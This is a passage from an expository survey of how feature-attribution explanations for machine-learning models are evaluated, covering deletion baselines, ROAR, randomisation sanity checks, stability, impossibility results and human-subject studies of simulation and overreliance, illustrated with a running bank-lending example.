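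A deletion test on the original network would have made those random pixels look extremely important. Zheng and colleagues likewise report cases where a standard removal metric scored completely random explanations higher than ones that matched the known answer.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that researchers usually describe this problem wrongly. If replacing a word lowers a particular trained model's score, the replacement certainly caused the change. Asking what would have happened if the altered text had been familiar to the model means asking about a different model with different training.

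Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, and it may not. Suppose developers train a language model to label single words as positive or negative, and an evaluator measures each word's importance by replacing it with the blank token. Every comparison then uses the model's score for a lone blank, which never occurred in training. That score depends largely on the random numbers the network started with and on settings its developers chose, and so does every importance score calculated from it. This argument is more convincing than the usual one, though it has less force when strange inputs occur in real use. For example, a bank that receives half-completed forms has good reason to find out what its model does with blanks.

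### What to put in the gap

One response is to look for a better baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, then repeated the test with different baselines, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the baseline, so someone could choose a baseline to favour a particular method.

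Even with a linear model, the way the input is changed can affect which feature appears to matter more. Take a score of 2a + b for an input where a = 1 and b = 5. Replacing a with zero changes the score by 2, and replacing b with zero changes it by 5, so b appears to matter more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a changes the score by 1 on average, while adding it to b changes the score by 0.5, so a appears to matter more. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models with a zero baseline, the best deletion scores go to methods that account for each feature's value, such as the gradient multiplied by the input. With added noise, the best scores go to methods that use the gradient alone. Because a linear model is transparent, this disagreement isn't caused by the difficulty of understanding neural networks.

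Insertion rankings changed much less with the baseline, but Picard and colleagues argue that this does not make insertion the safer test. They used the network's representations to measure how far each altered image was from the nearest training image, and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the images were still very far from the training data. A method can therefore score well by first restoring whatever most quickly makes the image resemble the training images to the network. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which optimises the insertion curve directly, notes that a network can also be highly confident about entirely black images.

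Filling the gap with realistic content causes a different problem. In a well-known example, a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it mistakes a husky in the snow for a wolf. If an evaluator removes the snow and has an image generator fill the space, the generator is likely to add more snow. The classifier's score for "wolf" then stays high, so an explanation that correctly identified the snow looks wrong.

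A good baseline has to remove information and keep the image familiar. Among the existing baselines Picard and colleagues tested, those that removed more information also made the images less familiar. They propose filling the gaps with an image generated to bring the activity in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. In their tests, this balanced the two aims better than the other baselines. This makes progress on the cause of the problem, but it does not show that the resulting rankings of explanation methods are correct. Each network also needs its own image, and the search for it may not find the best one. An earlier remedy, a combined score called SRG, did not fully stabilise the rankings when Picard and colleagues tried it with more methods and baselines.

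### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues had proposed a more drastic solution, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which trains models on images with pixels already removed so that such images are not new to them at test time. The evaluator calculates an attribution for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each with the average colour. The evaluator then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images, measures their accuracy, and repeats the process for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels. The better the attribution method, the faster accuracy should fall.

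They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 useless features and begun removing the useful ones.

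They then tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three image collections, training five networks for each condition. They compared these with random rankings and a simple filter that marks the edges of objects without using the network. Three popular methods (the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) did worse than random rankings at every level of removal. Averaging the attributions from 15 noisy copies of each image, a technique called SmoothGrad, did not help. Two related methods did much better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar weakness on smaller images, where accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients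 or guided backpropagation were removed.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) says that ROAR indicates more about how well a method finds a dataset's key features. In the loan example, suppose the bank deletes missed payments from all its records and retrains. If earlier defaults carry nearly the same information, the new model will use those and lose little accuracy. ROAR would then suggest that missed payments were unimportant, even if the original model relied on them entirely. The test also gives one result for a whole set of explanations, so an applicant can't use it to check whether hers is faithful.

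Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information. Testing at several levels of removal can help tell these apart, because accuracy falls sharply once all the pixels carrying the same information are gone. Their defence is reasonable, but it assumes that a drop in accuracy is good evidence for the attribution method, and later experiments weaken that assumption.

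### Blurring an attribution improves its score

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026), Song, Cha and Seo compared removing pixels at random with removing a single random rectangle, two methods that ignore the network. With half of each image gone, networks retrained on bird photographs were right 71% of the time after the scattered removal and 28% after the rectangle. With 90% gone, the figures were 62% and 5%. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a far better explanation, although neither contains any information about the network.

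They next blurred the attribution maps of real methods with two standard filters. The filters use only the map, so they cannot add information about the model. Blurring still usually improved the ROAR score, which is better when retrained accuracy is lower. In 81 comparisons covering three image collections, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, one filter lowered the average retrained accuracy in 74 and the other in 76. Many of the individual differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive. Across methods without added blurring, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

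In the original ROAR results, Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two best-performing methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Some of the top two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of what they removed. The random rankings used as a baseline also removed scattered pixels, so they were a weak comparison.

Song and colleagues also prove that a ranking with no information about the model can beat one that identifies the model perfectly. Their proof has the same structure as the following example. Defaults depend only on field A, but one model uses A and another mistakenly uses the irrelevant field B. A faithful method selects A for the first model and B for the second. A method that selects A regardless of the model does better under ROAR, because deleting A always removes the information needed to predict defaults.

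A faster alternative to ROAR has the same bias toward smooth maps. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes Remove and Debias (ROAD), which fills each missing pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus some noise. This is meant to hide the outline of the removed area, because a network could recognise a bicycle from a bicycle-shaped hole. Evaluators could then skip the retraining and still rank eight methods in nearly the same order. The rank correlation was 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least important first. But in Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring the maps improved the ROAD score in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons. They recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores. Their experiments cover only images, and the bias may differ for text or loan records,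 where features have no comparable spatial layout.

### Training the model to handle gaps

Hase and colleagues suggest training the model on texts with missing words. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, with the same label. Models trained this way lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average across six text datasets and coped much better with missing words. This helped more than any choice of replacement for the words. The evaluator also tests the same model that makes the decisions, and she can score a single explanation. But the developers have to train the model this way from the start. A regulator who receives a finished model cannot use the technique without changing the model she wants to inspect.

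Hase and colleagues used such models to compare existing explanation methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, with a simple random search, which tries random selections of words and keeps the one with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Given the same amount of computing, none of the existing methods consistently beat the random search. Only a more systematic search that they designed consistently beat it, and this search improved on the next best method by up to 5.4 points for sufficiency and 17 for comprehensiveness. Searching for explanations that maximise a metric makes sense if the metric is an evaluator's only criterion, but the explanations may be unfaithful if the metric is a poor measure of faithfulness.

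F-Fidelity, a method Zheng and colleagues presented in 2025, is more practical for a finished model. They copy the model and train the copy a little further on inputs with random parts missing. Since the gaps don't depend on any explanation, the copy can't learn to infer the answer from their shape, and the same copy works for every explanation method. They also limit how much of an input the evaluator may remove to the share that was missing in this extra training. If the limit is 10% and a text has 200 words, she can remove at most 20. Suppose an explanation marks 50 words and she wants to remove half of them. Instead of 25, she removes 20 drawn at random from the 50, then repeats the draw and averages the results.

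Zheng and colleagues tested the metric by adding increasing amounts of random error to an explanation method, so they knew in advance how the degraded versions should rank. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier metrics. It still uses a modified copy of the model, although the copy is much closer to the original than a network retrained from scratch. The test also assumes that the method was reasonably faithful before they degraded it. Evaluators more often have to choose between two good methods that disagree, which is harder than recognising that an explanation has become noisier.

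## Testing explanations against altered models and known answers

Most of the tests so far change the applicant's details and leave the model alone. An evaluator can instead change the model, keep the application the same, and check whether the explanation changes. If the bank replaced f with a model that had learned nothing and the applicant still got the same attribution, that attribution could not have reflected anything f had learned.

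Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. They worried that people were judging saliency methods by how convincing the pictures looked. An edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps, although it uses no model or training data. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may assume that the outline is why the network answered "bird".

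### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test destroys what the network has learned, one layer at a time:

1. The evaluator computes a saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. She replaces the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and computes the map again.
3. She does the same to the next layer down, and continues until the whole network is random.
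4. At each step, she measures how similar the new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while keeping the others intact. Their largest network, Inception v3, was an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and they randomised it in 17 stages. The smaller networks classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing.

| Method | How it works | After the weights are random |
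|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate at which the output changes with each pixel | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse map based on the last convolutional layer | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | The map stays the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | The map stays the same |
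| Integrated gradients | Average gradient between a blank image and the input, multiplied by the difference between the two | The outline stays, but the signs change |

For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They point out that if an explanation of CT scans stayed the same after the diagnoses were randomly assigned, it would explain nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

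Gradient and Grad-CAM maps also changed substantially in this test. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and a viewer could easily have found them sensible. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the checks, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail.

They used a very small network, with one convolutional layer, to show how a saliency map can trace edges. The gradient at each pixel in this network depends on which nearby units are switched on. Across a uniform area such as a clear sky, the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the weights are random. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

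### Integrated gradients and the choice of similarity measure

Whether integrated gradients passes the randomisation test depends on how the evaluator compares the maps. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird in its maps after randomising several stages of Inception. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

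Suppose the applicant's attributions are −0.30 for balance, −0.08 for income and +0.02 for age, and a random model gives +0.30, +0.08 and −0.02. The two explanations have opposite signs on every feature, and their rank correlation is −1. Dropping the signs makes the explanations identical and changes the correlation to 1.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already criticised an earlier version of the experiments. They were among the inventors of integrated gradients, which computes

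attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for pixel i between x′ and x,

where x′ is the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in the input gets exactly zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so maps from any two networks agree on most pixels before anyone compares the rest. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of unrelated positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are shared zeros.

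When they compared only the pixels that were not black, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. Even that correlation had little to do with the network, because two lists of random numbers, each multiplied by the same digit image, have a correlation of 0.424. When they included the signs, the correlation over the whole image fell to zero.

This is a good defence of the numbers that integrated gradients produces, but a weaker one of the pictures. Many viewers see a map that doesn't show whether values are positive or negative, and they couldn't tell from it whether the network had been trained. Sundararajan and Taly accept that poor visualisation can lose relevant information, and don't claim to have shown that such methods are trustworthy.

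The results for text are different again. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied integrated gradients to BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences from film reviews. After they randomised its layers, the new explanations had a median similarity to the originals of close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the attributions across that list to get one score per word. Positive and negative values tended to cancel out, which removed most of the effect of multiplying by the input.

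Adebayo and colleagues did not set a passing score, and current work still reports several measures side by side. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a saliency method and compares the method's maps for a trained network with those for a random one on 100 photographs. The similarity between the two sets of maps is 0.357 by one measure, 0.278 by another, and 0.042 by a third, which is based on how much the highlighted regions overlap.

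### Whether the task decides the result

A method can also fail a randomization test because of the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing except a digit, so a trained network uses the digit and a random network may respond to it too. The correct maps for the two networks could therefore look alike, and a method that produced similar maps would be working correctly. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centred object.

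They designed tasks for which a trained network should differ more from a random one. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. They then computed maps for whole digits. This time, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. It also passed their other tasks, as did the plain gradient.

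The experiment refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the model. The original failure still matters, because someone who uses the method on ordinary photographs can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that a check both methods can pass may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

Results also depend on the kind of network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They inspected 15 detections and scored how much the maps changed when the weights were random. On one network all four methods scored 7, and on another all four scored 5. On the third, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of integrated gradients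 scored 5. The results differ partly because the first network lacks the type of unit at which guided backpropagation discards negative values, so the method behaves like the plain gradient there.

### What a pass establishes

A method could ignore the applicant, use the weights of f only to seed a random number generator, and present the output as an attribution. Any change to the weights would give completely different numbers, so the method would pass the randomisation test even though its explanations would be worthless.

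Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this point for structural similarity, a common measure of how alike two images look. Maps of unrelated noise get close to the lowest possible similarity, which is the best result on the test. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 photographs and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient or integrated gradients.

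Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after layers are randomised. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones working. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake in a photograph, no layer above them can respond to it either, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map has to leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, its scores for the 1,000 possible labels still correlated strongly with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

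Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomising the model changes the explanation, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, because an explanation that stays the same even when the model's outputs have changed completely is useless for finding faults in the model, but a larger change in the explanation is not necessarily better.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their first version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, so that noisy methods lose some of their advantage. It narrowed the largest gap in similarity between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Their second version does not compare maps at all. It randomises the whole network and calculates

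(complexity of the new map − complexity of the original map) / complexity of the original map,

on the assumption that a random network should have a more disordered explanation. No method consistently did best on this measure across the datasets and networks they tried.

How an evaluator randomises the layers can still change the result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports correlations with the original map for one pair of images. At the fourth layer, the correlation was 0.02 when the layers were randomised from the top down, −0.18 when they were randomised from the bottom up, and 0.92 when only that layer was randomised.

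Developers can also modify a method so that it passes the checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients for all the labels instead of using only the gradient for the chosen label, and claims only that this "possibly" improves the maps. By 2026 researchers were treating the checks as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls them necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses weight randomisation only as a complement to other tests.

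*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, also describes the reverse check, in which the evaluator keeps the model's behaviour the same and the explanation should stay the same too. Suppose a model gives 3 points for every $1,000 in an applicant's account. The bank starts recording every balance as $10,000 higher than it is and adjusts the model to subtract the extra amount, so every applicant's score stays the same. For someone with $4,000, the gradient is still 3, but the gradient multiplied by the input rises from 3 × 4 = 12 to 3 × 14 = 42 only because the balance is recorded differently.

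### Stability

Stability is the requirement that similar inputs get similar explanations. One common measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation when the evaluator makes small changes to the input:

max-sensitivity = largest distance between e(x′) and e(x), for all x′ close to x.

Here e(x) is the explanation for input x, and lower scores are better. Stability matters because if a bank refuses two applicants who differ by one dollar of income and gives them unrelated reasons, they will reasonably doubt both reasons.

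An explanation can be stable without reflecting what the model learned. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured max-sensitivity (lower is more stable) for integrated gradients as they randomised Inception. Across ten images, the average was 0.289 for the trained network and 0.318 for the fully random one. For BERT, it fell from 0.330 to 0.281 after they randomised nearly every layer, so the explanations became slightly more stable as the model lost what it had learned.

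An unstable explanation can also be correct. At the bank with two rules, a faithful explanation has to change completely at an income of $60,000. If it lists the effects of another $1,000 in the account and of another missed payment, it is (3, 0) for an applicant who earns $59,900 and (0, −10) for one who earns $60,100. The distance between them is √(3² + 10²) ≈ 10.4, so the explanations score very poorly on stability even though both are accurate.

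The bank could improve the score by averaging each applicant's explanation with those of everyone whose income is within $1,000 of theirs. The first applicant's explanation would become (1.65, −4.5) and the second's (1.35, −5.5), which are only about 1.04 apart. Both would be wrong, because the bank doesn't apply a mixture of the two rules to any applicant.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a related proof by Fokkema and colleagues. It shows that attributions that vary continuously with the input can fail to show people how to change a decision. Suppose a bank's best advice switches from "ask for less" to "ask for more" at a certain loan size. If a negative attribution means "ask for less" and a positive one means "ask for more", a continuous attribution has to pass through zero at that loan size, where it corresponds to neither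 piece of advice.

Instability is therefore evidence against an explanation method only if the model treats the two inputs similarly. An evaluator can check this by having the model score applications that lie between them. If the score or its sensitivity to the features changes abruptly, the different explanations may reflect real behavior of the model that a regulator would want to know about.

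### Planted answers

Evaluators who lack a correct explanation to compare against can also create a model for which they already know part of it. For example, the bank's engineers could invent loan records in which only the postcode determines who defaults, train a model on them until it predicts almost perfectly, and check whether an attribution method picks out the postcode.

Yona and Greenfeld's other tasks work this way. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Each network classified 99% of test images correctly. For the same image, the first network's map should highlight the digit and the second's the shape, whereas an edge detector would mark both objects either way. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network.

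They also joined photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon. One photograph in each pair came from a group of five categories, which included espresso, and it alone determined the label. After training on these pairs, the network's maps highlighted only the espresso. Maps from a random network, and from one trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs, highlighted both photographs.

These results show that both methods can locate the relevant object in simple images, but not how precise the maps are, because Yona and Greenfeld judged them by eye. The planted answer is also approximate, since a network that names the shape correctly has to use the shape but might use only one corner of it. The network for photograph pairs was right only about 77% of the time, so it may have used the wrong photograph on some images.

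Success on planted answers also may not carry over to ordinary models. A single object determines the answer in each of these tasks, but a lending model may combine dozens of fields, some of which carry nearly the same information. A method that finds one decisive postcode might still misjudge how much a missed payment and an earlier default each contributed. Failure is more informative than success, because if a method misses a postcode that alone decides every case, the bank has little reason to trust it with a more complicated model.

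Bilodeau and colleagues avoid the problem of transfer by finding known answers in ordinary models. They ask a narrow question, such as whether the output would be higher if a particular feature went up or if it went down. To answer it, they make 20 copies of the input, vary only that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and run the model on each copy. They then check whether someone could have got the right answer from the attribution alone. They also ask whether the model is unusually sensitive to the feature.

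The researchers tested five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and examined 20 test examples. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

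### The impossibility result for feature attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that these failures are not just bad luck. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a set of inputs).
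- **Linearity.** If a model simply adds up a separate curve for each feature, the attribution for a feature depends only on its own curve.

The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to bend in different directions in different places. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify. The baseline must also include values outside the range the user is asking about, as it usually does.

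Take a lending model that adds up separate curves. By the two properties, the attribution for an applicant's balance has to equal the height of the balance curve at her balance minus its height at the baseline. Suppose she has $4,000 and the baseline is a customer with $20,000. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Curve at $4,000 | Effect of another $1,000 near $4,000 | Curve at $20,000 | Attribution for balance |
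|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +3 | 30 | −18 |
| B | 12 | −3 | 30 | −18 |
| C | 12 | +3 | 50 | −38 |

Saving a little more would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B, but her attribution would be the same for both. Models A and C give her the same scores at balances near her current one, yet their attributions for her differ greatly because they score a much richer customer differently.

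Suppose she sees an attribution of −18 and has to decide whether the bank uses A or B. If she answers "A" with probability p, she is right with probability p when the model is A and 1 − p when it is B. The two probabilities add up to 1, just as they would if she ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any two ways a model might respond to a feature near a given input, no rule for reading the attributions can make the two probabilities add up to more than 1 in the worst case.

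Unless the user knows more about the model, the theorem rules out two common inferences: that a positive attribution means increasing the feature will raise the output, and that an attribution of zero means the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a study of clinical trials that used near-zero Shapley values to conclude that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's overall survival result.

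One objection is that this is a worst case, since models like B might be rare in practice and a user who knew that could do better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues reply in part with a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is random and n is fixed. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. Their experiments with trained networks are stronger evidence, but those networks were fairly small.

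The theorem also does not show that the attributions are wrong. The figure of −18 correctly gives how far the balance curve at $4,000 lies below the curve at $20,000, but it is a mistake to read it as advice about saving another $1,000.

Several cases escape the result. If the model is linear, the common attribution methods all recover its behaviour. The gradient correctly shows the effect of a sufficiently small change, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs. Suppose she wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by at least 0.01, and she knows that the output never changes by more than the feature does. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula for the chance of detecting such an effect with n random trials is

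1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)ⁿ,

which is about 92% for five trials, with no false alarms. The cost rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. A bank can run that many on its own model easily, but an applicant with access only to the bank's website can't.

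## Whether explanations help people predict a model and make better decisions

An attribution can describe a model accurately without helping the loan officer who reads it. To study whether explanations help people, researchers measure at least four outcomes, which they often conflate: whether people like an explanation, trust the model, can predict its outputs, and make better decisions.

Suppose the bank shows attributions to half of its loan officers. They rate the attributions 6 out of 7 for quality and say they trust f more because it mostly seems to use the reasons they would have given. When the bank asks them to predict what f will decide about 50 new applicants, they get 33 right, the same number as the officers who saw no attributions. Knowing that one applicant's balance contributed −0.30 doesn't tell them whether the next applicant will be above or below the threshold. Over the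 following year, they lose more money to defaults than their colleagues because they have started to accept f's recommendations even when f is wrong. If the bank had looked only at the ratings, it would have called the attributions a success.

People can predict a model's outputs correctly and still not make better decisions. A loan officer who knows that f refuses everyone with less than $10,000 can predict those refusals perfectly, but she still can't tell which of those applicants would have repaid.

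Trust is often measured with questionnaires, and the answers may reflect things other than the explanation. In a survey of AI users, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* found that trust was more closely related to how accurate people thought a system was than to how well they felt they understood it. Lower trust is also sometimes better. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, includes two studies in which explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the AI's advice was wrong.

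### How to run a simulation test

Showing people an application with its explanation and asking what f decides is a flawed test of prediction, because many explanations contain the answer. LIME, for example, displays the output that its small linear model predicts, so a participant can read it off. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, list three earlier studies in which participants saw explanations of the same items they were asked about. They also found no earlier study that compared the same examples with and without explanations.

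Their forward simulation test has four stages:

1. Participants study 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's prediction but no explanation.
2. Without looking back at the examples, they predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the inputs from stage 2 again.

The change in accuracy between stages 2 and 4 estimates the effect of the explanations. The explanations can't reveal the test answers because they are about different inputs from those in the tests.

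In a counterfactual simulation test, participants see an input, the correct answer, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predict the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

Hase and Bansal chose inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, so participants who gave the correct answer instead of predicting the model's answer would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the alterations changed the model's output. Participants also had to answer every question. If they could skip some, a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs might look better than it is.

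### Five explanation methods in the same test

Hase and Bansal analysed 2,166 responses from 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews by whether they were positive, and another classified personal records by whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7% of outputs for the reviews and 70.7% for the records. The table combines both kinds of test and gives the change in percentage points.

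| Method | What participants saw | Change, reviews | Change, records | Rating out of 7, reviews | Rating out of 7, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for five features | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | A rule that usually guarantees the same output | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | A similar case and the features that matter to the match | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
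| Decision boundary | Step-by-step edits that reverse the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

LIME's gain on the records was the only statistically significant change in the table. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test instead, prototypes improved counterfactual simulation by a statistically significant 9.5 points but did not improve forward simulation.

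This is weak evidence for either method. The two groupings involve 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would come out significant by chance if no method worked. Most of the margins of error were around 9 or 10 points, so the study could also have missed useful gains. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but participants always saw the explanations in the second round, after studying the material once, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown whether it did.

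One example shows why a correct explanation may not help people predict a model. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The explanation method Anchor said that sentences like this containing "bittersweet" usually get a positive rating. Participants had to say whether the rating changed when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. Anchor's rule only covers sentences containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help with the altered one. After participants had seen explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

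Participants' ratings were not a good guide to which explanations helped. The composite was among the highest-rated methods for the records, but it improved accuracy there by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal also tested whether people predicted better after seeing explanations they had rated more highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, which is consistent with either a modest relationship or none.

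### Readable models and unnoticed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both how well people could predict a model and how well they made decisions with its help. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. For each apartment, every participant with a model saw the same facts and the same predicted price, so any differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

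In the first experiment, 1,250 participants either had no model or belonged to one of these four groups. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, m, and estimated the apartment's price themselves. The researchers measured

simulation error = |m − guess of the model's prediction|

deviation = |m − own estimate of the price|.

Suppose someone guesses that the model will predict $1.0 million, sees that it predicts $1.2 million, and estimates the price at $1.1 million. Her simulation error is $200,000 and her deviation is $100,000.

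People who saw the weights of the two-feature model had the lowest simulation error, as expected. They also reported 0.25 points more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. However, they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than that group did. On ordinary apartments, participants were less accurate than the model on average, so they would have done better by following it more closely.

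The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models add $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they priced the apartment much too high. People who saw the weights could have worked out the mistake from them, but they stayed closer to this price than people who didn't see the weights.

A second experiment with 750 people and much lower prices gave the same results. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and showing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people shown the weights had too much information to take in and so overlooked the odd layout. Another possibility was that participants in the first two experiments had anchored on their own guesses about the model.

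The fourth experiment tested these ideas by dropping the guessing step and warning half of its 800 participants about unusual layouts. People who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model, but the warning largely removed this difference. This supports the information overload explanation. Anchoring on a guess about the model can't explain the result, because participants didn't make one.

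The displayed weights were the model's entire calculation, so the problem arose even though the explanation was faithful. The study does not show that transparency is useless for finding errors, because the researchers themselves used the weights to work out where the model would fail and chose the apartment with three bathrooms on that basis. An engineer looking for faults may therefore benefit from information that distracts someone pricing one apartment after another. All four experiments used laypeople and one kind of model, so the results may differ for experts or other tasks.

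### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

Participants who accepted the inflated price were overrelying on the model. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect output from an AI system, or delegating a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice. People rely on a model appropriately when they accept its correct advice and override its incorrect advice.

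For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy of a person with a model is

p × a + (1 − p) × r,

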